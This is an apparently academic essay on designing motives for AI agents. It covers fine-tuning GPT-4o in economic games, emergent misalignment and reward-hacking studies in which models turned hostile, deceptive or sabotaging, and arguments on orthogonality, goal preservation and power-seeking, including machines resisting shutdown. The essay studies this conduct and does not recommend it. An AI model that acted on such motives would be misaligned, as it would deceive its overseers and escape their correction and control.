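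For each version, Lu and colleagues generated 400 sets of payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, calculated the best strategy, and trained GPT-4o on the answers and the working. They then tested both versions on the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and the ultimatum game.

| Decision | GPT-4o | Trained to be selfish | Trained as *homo moralis* | A perfectly selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 98% | 0% | 89% | Never |
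| Returns money in the trust game | 95% | 55% | 88% | Never |
| Accepts an unequal offer in the ultimatum game | 92% | 56% | 49% | Always |

Only the first row looks like a success for the selfish version. In the trust game, it shared the money in 33 per cent of cases when keeping it would have brought 80 points, and in 77 per cent when keeping it would have brought 90, so it shared more often when it had more to gain by keeping the money. In the most unequal version of the ultimatum game, it turned down 15 points every time and took 10 instead.

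The *homo moralis* version also departed from its utility function. According to Lu and colleagues, *homo moralis* should propose an unequal split in the ultimatum game and accept any offer. The trained version always proposed an equal split and accepted about half of the unequal offers.

Even in the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish version cooperated whenever it moved first. With one set of payoffs, it cooperated in all 50 trials, although its stated beliefs about its partner implied that it would get about 28 points by cooperating and 50 by defecting. Lu and colleagues suggest that this happened because cooperation was the best first move in many of the examples they chose. The model seems to have learned the usual answer better than the motive behind it.

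Lu and colleagues also tested the two versions on problems very different from the training game. They asked how willing each would be, on a scale from 0 to 100, to buy a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save 20 pedestrians. The selfish version averaged 87.5 when told to imagine riding with a coworker and 20 when told to imagine riding with a relative. The *homo moralis* version averaged about 66 in both cases. Lu and colleagues interpret the selfish version's answers as self-interest that responds to personal stakes. But the model was told to imagine itself in the car both times, so a purely selfish buyer should have refused both times and bought a car that protects its passengers. The selfish version showed almost no interest in the car that protects its passengers.

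In a simulated market, two copies of the same agent set prices for 300 rounds. The price would be 1.47 if each seller maximised its own profit in a single round, and 1.93 if one owner controlled both.

| Prompt stresses | GPT-4o | Trained to be selfish | Trained as *homo moralis* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run profit | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| Undercutting the rival | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |

The *homo moralis* sellers charged the least, and Lu and colleagues consider this consistent with the sellers' moral preferences. Lower prices are better for customers, but the utility function counts only the seller's own profit. A seller who asks what it would earn if its rival did the same should want a price closer to the monopoly level, so the *homo moralis* sellers should have charged more than the selfish ones. They charged less under both prompts, although with only three runs for each pairing and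 prompt, the differences might be partly luck.

Fine-tuning clearly changed GPT-4o's behavior in situations unlike the training game, and the two resulting agents behave differently from each other. But neither agent reliably has the motive its designers specified. When Lu and colleagues estimated κ from the choices of the *homo moralis* version, they got 0.41, near the target of 0.5. For the selfish version they got 0.17, although its target was 0 and GPT-4o had started at 0.05.

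The experiment also can't show whether a designer can change a motive without changing the reasoning, because the model learned a method of calculation from the examples along with the motive. It answered short factual questions about as accurately as before training, but such questions test memory more than reasoning.

Another of their results suggests that reasoning and motives may be hard to separate in practice. OpenAI had optimised o3-mini and o4-mini for science, mathematics and programming. Without any fine-tuning by Lu and colleagues, these models almost never cooperated in the same games. They may have treated each game as a puzzle whose solution is to collect the most points. They also differ from GPT-4o in other ways, so the training in reasoning may not be the cause. If it is, a designer who improves an agent's reasoning could accidentally make it more selfish.

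### Whether a model has preferences to change

Asking whether a designer has changed a language model's ranking makes little sense if the model's choices don't come from one. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Yiting Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a version of Andreoni and Miller's test, along with similar tests about risk, time and food. The model's choices were more consistent than those of human subjects, but they became less consistent when the wording of the questions changed.

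Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the tests on risk and on sharing with four newer models. When the models divided points with another player over 25 rounds, their average scores on Afriat's index ranged from 0.968 to 0.999, where 1 means no contradictions. Averages for people in comparable experiments range from 0.860 to 0.967. The Llama model that Zhang and colleagues later altered had the lowest average of the four.

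Llama's score for sharing depended heavily on the format of the questions. It was 0.968 when Wang and colleagues asked the 25 questions one at a time with the earlier answers in view, but 0.756 when they put all 25 in a single prompt. Switching to multiple-choice answers lowered it from 0.968 to 0.936. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, also became less consistent with each change, while the scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to 1.

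Wang and colleagues also told the models to act as people of a particular sex, age, education, ethnicity or occupation. None of these descriptions significantly changed any model's consistency, but they significantly changed the choices in 36 per cent of comparisons in games such as the dictator game. This is some of the best evidence that a designer can change what a language model prefers while its choices stay consistent. It would be stronger if both findings came from the same task. Wang and colleagues used budgets to measure consistency and games to measure preferences, and the descriptions may have had little effect on anything in the budget task.

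An agent can also easily achieve high consistency by following a simple rule. GPT-4o gave exactly half in the dictator game every time, so Xue and Ohtsubo's warning about students who "split it evenly" applies to the model too.

Economists have tested the limits of this consistency in choices about risk. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments with different expected returns and risks. The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive. However, moving an option within the list, or adding a third option that was plainly worse than one already there, could change how strongly a model favoured an option. These changes usually left the order of preference the same, and they affected choices mainly when a model was nearly indifferent.

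Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned an open model to have particular attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched their targets. So designers can install some preferences precisely. But one number can describe each of these attitudes, which cover only one kind of investment choice. Concern for other people is much harder to install, because it ought to show up in every situation where someone needs help.

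In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) report less consistent preferences. They asked models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash about general principles and then had them choose in specific situations. Small changes to the prompt often reversed the choice, though some of these reversals are compatible with a stable ranking. For example, one general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but one of the situations that followed involved sacrificing two. A person could accept the first and reject the second without contradicting herself. Another general question was whether people care more about looks than money when they choose a partner. The model then had to choose a partner as "Peter", and its choice in that role needn't match its prediction about people in general.

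Even so, Gu and colleagues give a designer reason to worry. If she tests her agent's benevolence with one wording, she can't assume it will be equally benevolent when a user describes the situation differently. The students in List's experiments were no more consistent.

### When narrow training changes everything else

A designer who trains a motive into a model may also change motives that she wasn't thinking about. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. In about 20 per cent of its answers to a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful advice or expressed hostile views, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did this on the same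 questions.

In a second version, Betley and colleagues used the same kind of flawed code, but the user explained that he needed it for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples didn't become hostile, so the code alone can't have caused the change. The most likely explanation is that the first set of examples shows an assistant willing to harm the user, and the model learned to be that sort of assistant in general.

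Later work supports this explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, as Zhang and colleagues did, and found a feature associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also reversed most of the misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner and colleagues produced the same effect by training on bad medical advice, and 99 per cent of their models' answers were still coherent.

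Coherent answers are a low standard for reasoning, but these models could clearly still understand a question and give a relevant answer. Their apparent motives changed much more than their competence did. To that extent, the experiments support the idea that motives and reasoning can vary separately. They also show that training sets motives imprecisely, since nobody had asked for an assistant that wanted to enslave people. A model that says it wants this in a fifth of its answers may be playing a villain inconsistently rather than pursuing a settled aim.

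Training can also have good effects beyond the behaviour it targets. After Lu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on prisoner's dilemmas, the model became much harder to trick into giving harmful answers, although none of the examples dealt with such requests. They treat this as a welcome sign that their method generalises. But a designer has no more control over an unplanned improvement than over an unplanned deterioration.

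Designers may be able to partly control which motive an agent learns by giving reasons along with the examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training and then deceived and sabotaged in other settings. When the researchers told the models during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks, the models still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct mostly disappeared. A designer who wants a benevolent agent may likewise need to show it why someone would help, because examples of helping fit many motives, including a wish to please observers.

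## Whether any goal can go with any level of intelligence

Narrow training made some language models hostile without making them incoherent, but perhaps a mind far more capable than any person would see that some goals are not worth having. The standard example of a highly capable mind that wouldn't see this is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, not to sell them or please its makers. If it were intelligent enough to overcome resistance, it would turn everything within reach, including people, into paperclips.

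Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who devised the example, argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that such a machine is possible. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal, his term for a motive. He calls it that because he pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph, where a position on one doesn't determine the position on the other.

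Bostrom's thesis is about which minds can exist, and by "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Castelfranchi's claim is about what the definition of subjective rationality permits, and an agent can be subjectively rational without much of that skill. For example, a chess beginner who plays the best move she can see is subjectively rational, even though she isn't good at chess.

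Bostrom's claim and Castelfranchi's could each be true without the other. If every sufficiently intelligent mind came to care about other people, Bostrom would be wrong, but a selfish agent, if there were one, could still be rational under the definition. If Parfit is right that it is irrational not to care about pain on future Tuesdays, Castelfranchi's claim needs a restriction. Bostrom's does not, because a man with this indifference could still be an excellent planner. Bostrom wrote about intelligence instead of rationality partly to avoid that dispute.

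People use the thesis to claim that a highly intelligent mind with a given goal is possible, that people could build one, or that they are likely to. Bostrom makes only the first and weakest claim, and adds in a footnote that a possible combination of intelligence and goal may be hard to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the case for hostile AI wrongly moves from what is possible to what is likely.

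### Why such a machine seems possible

Bostrom's main argument is that planning can serve any goal. A machine that plans by predicting the results of each action and counting the paperclips could use the same predictions to count recovered patients instead. He suggests that we find the paperclip machine hard to believe in because all the intelligent minds we know are human. Evolution gave people an interest in food, safety, children and reputation, but a machine with a different origin need not care about any of these.

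Bostrom's thesis resembles Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire, but it doesn't depend on that view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine might have a desire strong enough to override them, or be highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

The thesis has exceptions, which is why Bostrom writes "more or less". A very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom's Oxford colleague Stuart Armstrong concedes in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to consult. Neither exception rules out benevolence, which may be complicated but exists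 in some intelligent people.

Armstrong defends what remains by starting with AIXI, a mathematical design for an agent that maximises whatever reward its designer specifies. No real computer could run AIXI, but he imagines giving an agent like it the goal of making paperclips and asking it to design the best paperclip maker that a real computer could run. Anyone who thinks that no intelligent machine could have this goal must believe that even the AIXI-like agent would fail, and that a human society with a million years and enormous resources would fail too, however badly it wanted to succeed.

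A society threatened into making paperclips would probably be good at it. However, its members would make them only to avoid punishment, so the example doesn't show that an intelligent mind could want paperclips for their own sake. Armstrong suggests building the threat into the machine, with one part that measures progress on paperclips and punishes the rest for falling short. He counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, and the whole machine would do that. This test is looser than wanting something for its own sake, but it is enough if we care about what the machine will do.

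Armstrong's best argument that people could build a superintelligent paperclip maker uses an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. We could connect the oracle to a simpler program that queries it for the number of paperclips each available action would produce, then picks the action with the highest number. Together, the two would be a superintelligent paperclip maker. Anyone who denies this has to say that nobody could build the oracle, although any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions. The argument assumes that the oracle will answer whoever asks, and won't refuse to help with goals it disapproves of. Armstrong acknowledges that his arguments about what people could build fall short of proof.

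### Whether it would think better of its goal

Some philosophers believe that there are moral facts, and that anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them. On this view, a superintelligent machine would not turn people into paperclips, because it would presumably understand moral facts better than we do. Bostrom replies that a machine could be very good at finding means to its ends and still lack whatever else it takes to understand moral facts fully.

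The mathematician Olle Häggström gives three conditions that this objection requires in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover it, and any such agent that knows it must act on it. Philosophers dispute all three conditions, and Häggström doubts that they all hold. He accepts that if they did, the paperclip machine would probably give up its goal. This might not benefit us, because if the true morality required maximizing pleasure, the machine might replace us with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

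Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object without explicitly assuming moral facts. They imagine a superintelligent program whose goal is to win at Go. People who worry about such programs expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that it could win by bribing or killing its opponent. To think of these things, it has to look beyond the board. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can do this would never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. People often do. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

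Müller and Cannon conclude that the usual argument for AI catastrophe relies on two kinds of intelligence. A machine needs general intelligence to escape human control, but the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for the narrower skill of pursuing a given goal.

Häggström replies that the machine can consider whether another goal would be better, but that it needs a standard to judge by. Until it changes its goal, that standard is the number of paperclips. It will therefore consider whether keeping or replacing the goal would produce more paperclips, and will almost always decide to keep it. It may fully understand that killing people causes suffering and see no reason to care.

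In some cases, however, a machine would change its goal. Häggström imagines a machine whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. A more powerful machine offers to build and maintain a mountain of paperclips if the first machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the first machine refuses, the more powerful one threatens to destroy it and every paperclip it finds. The first machine changes its goal because this leads to more paperclips.

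In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. This may show that dropping a goal isn't irrational, but an agent still has its old goal while it is deciding whether to change it. A machine that chooses by how many paperclips it expects each option to produce will therefore normally decide to keep its goal.

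Häggström's reply works best for a machine with a single goal. The adult who lets the child win cares about the child as well as about winning, so she doesn't need a standard outside all her motives. A machine with many motives could similarly revise one in light of the others. Häggström also admits that his defence is partly circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. He considers an intermediate possibility, suggested by Armstrong, that machines that reflect on their goals end up with one of a limited number of them. A designer would then have to start her machine close to a good goal.

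### Values that come with the intelligence

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that the thesis doesn't apply to language models. In his account, organisms acquired values because they had to stay alive, and natural selection shaped those values to guide their behaviour. Language models have no drive to survive, but they absorb human values along with knowledge from human writing. Heylighen thinks this is how they can tell what is relevant to a problem.

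He also argues that intelligence without such values would run into the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless facts and consequences matter. A realistic utility function would have to cover so many interacting variables that no physical computer could evaluate it.

An agent needs some way to ignore most of the world, but it doesn't need human values for this. A paperclip maker has to attend to the price of steel and can ignore most poetry. It can also use rough estimates, as a company does when it pursues profit without calculating every consequence of its decisions. Heylighen himself holds that a language model has no goals of its own and takes them from its users' prompts. If so, the same model can serve many different goals, which is close to what we would expect from the orthogonality thesis. He could answer that the model's learned values still affect how it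 pursues what users ask for.

His objection is much stronger against the claim that a paperclip maximiser is likely. Developers don't pick goals at random from everything a mind could want, and a model trained on human writing probably ends up with motives that people would recognise. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, than one with human-like values. Language models make this doubtful, because they acquire at least a rough imitation of human values without anyone specifying them. But the motives they acquire may not be benevolent, because human writing is full of cruelty as well as kindness, and the experiments on altering models' motives show that training can bring out either.

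### Different goals, the same means

Even if a designer can give a machine any goal, she may have less choice about how it behaves. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, including surviving, keeping their goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

A machine whose only goal is for the patients in a hospital to recover would have some of the same reasons to act as the paperclip machine. Neither can do any more for its goal if someone switches it off. Both could use more money and computing power, and both have a reason to stop anyone from changing their goals. A modest goal doesn't necessarily remove these reasons. Bostrom points out that a machine whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to check that it has made 32, if it had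 no better use for them.

J. Dmitri Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because he cares more about the time it would take. A machine that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and develop new technology on the way.

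To test Bostrom's thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are selected at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices she is likely to make. He finds that Sia tends to leave less to chance, to preserve her desires, and to make choices that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources.

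Simple cases show how random desires can lead to predictable choices. If Sia can have A, B or a coin toss between them, the toss can't be better than both, so she will never choose it unless she likes A and B equally. Now suppose one button lets her choose between A and B later, and another commits her to A. Ignoring ties, she is as likely to prefer B as A. If she prefers B, she presses the first button. If she prefers A, either button will do, and we can assume she picks one at random. So she presses the first button three times out of four.

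Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves more general results of this kind. He treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. His agents maximise expected utility, and he assumes little about what they want except that they prefer some outcomes to others and that every outcome is equally likely to be their favourite. Such an agent is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another does and something more, as the first button does, and is practically certain to choose it if it extends what the agent can do in every direction.

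Suppose the world can end up full of paperclips, with all the patients well, or with neither. A machine in a weak position can make any one of these outcomes 50 per cent likely, with the other two at 25 per cent each. A machine in a strong position can make any one of them 80 per cent likely, with the other two at 10 per cent each. The paperclip machine and the hospital machine both prefer the strong position, and so does any machine that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes.

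Both machines will also take risks to reach the strong position. Suppose each cares only about its favourite outcome, and a failed attempt would leave it with no chance of that outcome. If the attempt fails with probability p, it is worth making as long as (1 − p) × 0.8 is greater than 0.5. The benevolent machine and the non-benevolent one will therefore both accept up to a 37.5 per cent chance of failure.

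### Where the prediction stops

Real options are seldom this easy to compare. Tarsney proves that, without knowing more about an agent's desires, we can't rank all positions by power in a way that always predicts which one it is more likely to choose. In a version of his example with four possible outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. The table shows the chance of an outcome that satisfies the agent.

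| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can raise one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied by any outcome except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Satisfied by only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Two benevolent machines can want different kinds of power. One that only wants to prevent a famine will choose the first position, and one that wants the best possible world for everyone will choose the second.

Tarsney and Gallow also differ on survival. Tarsney points out that a machine that survives can always do nothing, so with some idealisation, survival gives it every option that being switched off would, and usually more. But Gallow allows Sia to have desires about anything, including whether she exists. If she wants to be switched off, surviving and doing nothing would not satisfy that desire.

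In a discussion of his draft, Gallow said the assumption to question was how he spread probability over Sia's desires. This matters a great deal for real machines, because their desires will depend on how people train them. Tarsney doesn't claim that those desires will be close to random either. He thinks his results are most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. That power would make nearly every goal easier to achieve. The results are much less informative about an agent among many rivals of similar strength, for whom seeking power takes a lot of resources and is dangerous.

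A benevolent machine has another reason to hold back, because it cares about the harm it does to people. Suppose each machine is now certain to reach the strong position if it tries, but doing so would hurt people outside the hospital. The paperclip machine still prefers 0.8 to 0.5. If the hospital machine cares about those people too, and counts their injuries as a loss of 0.4 on a scale where its patients' recovery is worth 1, the strong position is worth only 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 to it, so it stays where it is. If it counts the injuries as a loss of only 0.2, the strong position is worth 0.6, and it will hurt people to get there. If it cares only about its own patients, it will behave exactly like the paperclip machine.

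A designer who wants to prevent this could give the machine a rule against seizing power. The machine would follow the rule even when breaking it would do more good, as Clara does with her promise. Tarsney acknowledges that agents may have an aversion to seizing power, in which case nobody can be certain that they will choose the more powerful position. He adds that if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so agents in general might still lean towards power.

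## Benevolence and efficiency in small games

The hospital machine chooses alone, and if it cares enough about bystanders, it leaves them unharmed. When several agents affect one another, what each achieves also depends on what the others do, and well-meaning agents can leave one another with less than selfish agents would have had. Castelfranchi conceded that benevolence might make an agent less efficient. Benevolence can also make agents more efficient, as when two players in the prisoner's dilemma both want the largest combined payoff.

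In the games below, each player chooses rationally given their own preferences, but efficiency is still measured by the money or other goods they receive.

### How much benevolence a prisoner's dilemma takes

In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose each player adds *a* times the other's payoff to its own, so that *a* = 0 is selfishness and *a* = 1 is equal concern for both. The table shows how a player then scores the four outcomes.

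| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 3a | 5a |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 + a |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 + 3a ≥ 5, which means a ≥ 2/3. If the other player defects, cooperating is at least as good when 5a ≥ 1 + a, which means a ≥ 1/4. Cooperating with a defector takes less benevolence because the player gives up 1 and the other gains 4, whereas with a cooperator the player gives up 2 and the other gains 3.

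Players with a weight below 1/4 therefore both defect, as selfish players do. Once the weight reaches 2/3, cooperation is best whatever the other player does, and both players get 3.

When a is between 1/4 and 2/3, each player wants to do the opposite of the other. At a = 1/2, for example, a player facing a cooperator scores 5 by defecting and 4.5 by cooperating. Against a defector, the player scores 2.5 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. In both equilibria, one player cooperates and the other defects, with the cooperator's own payoff being 0 and the defector's 5. These outcomes are Pareto efficient but unequal, and because the players choose at the same time, they cannot tell which of them should defect.

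The players might also choose at random. In this third equilibrium, each cooperates with probability (4a − 1)/(1 + a), which leaves the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting. At a = 1/2 this probability is two thirds, so both defect only one time in nine, and each gets about 2.6 on average. At a = 0.3 both defect 72 per cent of the time, and each gets about 1.4 on average. Moderate benevolence is thus better than none here, but players who have it can still both defect and get 1 each.

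*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) proposes a measure of how much concern for the group a game requires. Each player's payoff is increased by α times everyone's total payoff, and the measure is the smallest α at which some equilibrium gives the largest possible total. In this game, a player facing a cooperator scores 3 + 6α by cooperating and 5 + 5α by defecting, so α must be at least 2. A player with α = 2 counts its own payoff three times and the other's twice, which gives the other's payoff the same relative weight of 2/3.

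The threshold depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector got 5.9 instead of 5, an agent who cooperated with a cooperator would get 2.9 less than by defecting, and the other would get 3 more, so the weight would have to be at least 0.97. Agents whose designer made them benevolent enough to cooperate in one prisoner's dilemma may therefore all defect in another.

### Giving too much

She might play safe by making them as benevolent as possible. But suppose each of two players can either keep 3 for herself or give 1 to the other.

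| | Other keeps | Other gives |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | 3, 3 | 4, 0 |
| **Give** | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |

Two players who care only about each other will both give, because a gift leaves the recipient with 1 more whatever she does. They end up with 1 each, while two selfish players keep what they have and get 3 each. Neither altruist makes a mistake, since each does the most she can for the other. *Mutual Support in Games* makes this point about a married couple who each choose the other's favourite type of music. Both spouses maximise their own utilities, which happen to be altruistic.

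Players who want the largest total avoid this problem by keeping the 3, because giving would turn it into 1. A player who weights the other's payoff by *a* relative to their own will give only if *a* is more than 3, so the loss comes from caring far more about the other person than about oneself.

The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn calls a game like this an altruist's dilemma. In Heckathorn (1996), it arises from a prisoner's dilemma when the good that people produce by cooperating becomes less valuable. If a gift in the game above were worth 5 to its recipient, two givers would get 5 each and two keepers 3 each. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and two people who cared only about each other would do better than two selfish people. If a gift were worth less than 3, the two who cared only about each other would do worse, although they would still give for the same reason.

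A much smaller excess of concern can also be costly. In an example from *Prisoners' Dilemmas and Reciprocal Altruists* (Tilley 1999), two players choose between C and D. They get $20 each if both choose C and $19 each if both choose D. If they choose differently, the one who chose C gets $40 and the other gets nothing. Selfish players both choose C. Suppose instead that each player gives a weight of 0.45 to her own money and 0.55 to the other's.

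| | Other chooses C | Other chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose C** | 20 | 0.45 × 40 = 18 |
| **Choose D** | 0.55 × 40 = 22 | 19 |

D now scores higher in both columns, so both players choose it and each gets $19. Both end up a dollar worse off because each tried to be generous to the other.

With weights of exactly 0.5, they would not both choose D. Tilley points out that two such players rank every outcome in the same order, and that people who agree about which outcomes are better cannot be in a prisoner's dilemma. But his example shows that this protection is easily lost, and he doubts that many real people are so exactly impartial. The protection also depends on both players having the motive.

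*When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (2006) uses a simple model to show that people who care about others, but less than about themselves, can end up with lower total welfare than selfish people would. This outcome need not be Pareto-inefficient, because one of them may still be better off than if they were all selfish.

The same caution applies to what *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) calls altruistic perversity, in which a population with some altruists does worse than an entirely selfish one. The giving game has a simple version of this, where replacing one of two selfish players with someone who cares only about the other player lowers the total from 6 to 4. The outcome is still Pareto efficient, because the selfish player has 4 and could not get more.

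### Parents who put their own children first

Most people are neither selfish nor equally concerned about everybody. They care especially about their families, friends, patients or fellow citizens, and Parfit shows that this kind of concern can be self-defeating.

In his most extreme case, two strangers each have four children in mortal danger. They can't communicate, and each can save either one of her own children or three of the other's. The table shows how many children survive in each family, assuming the parents don't rescue the same child. The first number in each cell is for the family of the parent who chooses the row.

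| | Other saves one of her own | Other saves three of yours |
|---|---|---|
| **Save one of your own** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Save three of the other's** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

A parent who wants as many of her own children as possible to live should save one of her own, whatever the other parent does. If both do this, two children survive, even though six could have survived. The numbers have the same order as the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, but neither parent is trying to get anything for herself.

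A prisoner's dilemma therefore does not require selfishness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that people who rationally pursue any goals individually may all have less success than if they had not. Parfit gives further examples, such as lawyers who each put their own client first and governments that each put their own citizens first. These cases require only that people have different aims, that each person's success depends partly on what others do, and that nobody's choice influences anyone else's.

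Parfit thinks that ordinary morality should change. When everyone would do better for their own children if nobody gave their own priority, he thinks that ideally nobody should. Some people will refuse, so he also looks for the number of participants that makes joining in worthwhile. Suppose ten fishermen have overfished their waters. When one of them catches less, his own children lose three meals a week, but the stock recovers enough to give the children of all ten families one more meal each. If only he does it, his children end up with two fewer meals. If four do it, their children each end up with one more meal than if nobody had. Parfit would say that each fisherman ought to catch less if he believes that at least four will.

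This is still a sacrifice for each fisherman, since he could feed his own children two more meals by going back to his old catch while the others kept their catches the same. But if the fishermen can talk to one another, ordinary morality already provides a solution. Each can promise to catch less if the others promise the same, and making this promise is the best thing he can do for his children.

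A parent who loves her children may find it impossible to let one of them die to save three strangers. Parfit thinks it is better on the whole that parents have such love, even though four people die as a result in this case, so he doesn't conclude that parents should love all children equally. A motive can thus be worth having in general and still produce a terrible outcome in a particular game.

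### Hi-Lo

Parents who all wanted as many children as possible to survive could not defeat their aim in this way. If two people share an aim and together achieve it as well as possible, neither could have served it better by acting differently. But each may do the best she can, given what the other does, without the two of them reaching the best result.

The simplest example is Hi-Lo. Two players each choose high or low. They get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if they choose differently, so the totals are 4, 2 and 0. If both choose low, a player who wants the largest total has no reason to switch alone, because switching would reduce the total from 2 to 0. Both choosing low is therefore an equilibrium, as it is for selfish players.

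No amount of benevolence changes this. The two players always receive the same amount, so adding *a* times the other's payoff multiplies every score by 1 + *a* and leaves the ranking unchanged. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* would give Hi-Lo a level of zero, because selfish players already have an equilibrium with the largest total. The measure depends only on whether such an equilibrium exists, not on whether the players will reach it.

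A player who tries to justify choosing high can conclude only that she should choose high if she expects the other player to, and the other player is in the same position. Each player's expectation depends on the other's, and the expectation that both will choose low supports itself equally well. This difficulty is hard to see because choosing high seems so obvious.

She could assume that the other player is equally likely to choose high or low. High would then give her 1 on average and low only 0.5, so she should choose high. But if he reasons as she does, he will certainly choose high, so she has reached the right answer from an assumption that she should no longer believe.

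### Asking what we should do

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden thought that the difficulty comes from each player asking "What should I do?" In Hi-Lo, the answer depends on the other player, who is asking the same thing. In team reasoning, a player instead asks "What should *we* do?" She compares the four combinations of choices, sees that both choosing high is the best, and does her part in it.

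In *Theories of Team Agency* (2007), Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold set this out as a pattern of inference, with explicit premises about the situation and the agents' goals. A team reasoner's premises about the team's options are enough to single out a combination in Hi-Lo, whereas an individual reasoner, whose premises concern her own options, needs a further premise about the other player to reach a choice. The players also need to regard themselves as a team and to know this about each other.

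Bacharach and Sugden disagreed about what a player should do when she isn't sure that her partner is reasoning this way. Bacharach held that the team consists of whoever identifies with it, and that those people should follow the plan that works best given the chance that others don't. If the team in our prisoner's dilemma wants the largest total, she should cooperate even with a partner who may be selfish, because even a lone cooperator raises the total. Sugden held that a player is committed to doing her part only if she has reason to believe that the others will do theirs.

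Critics can object that team reasoning is no longer a theory about motives. In Hi-Lo, both players want the largest total before and after they begin to reason as a team. The change is in who makes the choice, the individual or the pair. Castelfranchi proposed giving agents motives such as concern for the group, but these players already have that motive and can still fail.

He could reply by adding another motive. Suppose each player also gives herself 3 points for choosing high. If the other chooses low, high now scores 3 and low scores 2, and if the other chooses high, high scores 7 and low scores 0. Both players will then choose high using only individual reasoning. But whoever added the 3 points had to know which choice was part of the best combination, and would have to work this out again for every new game. A more general motive, such as wanting to do one's part in whatever is best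 for the group, would avoid this, but an agent who had it would first have to ask what is best for the group to do, which is team reasoning.

Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma wants only her own payoff but cooperates because cooperation is best for the pair. Defecting would have served her preferences better whatever the other player did, so she isn't subjectively rational. A defender of team reasoning has to say either that she is no longer choosing by her own preferences or that we should judge the team's choice instead of hers. In Hi-Lo, a player's own preferences don't conflict with what is best for the pair, since a player who expects the other to choose high does best by choosing high too.

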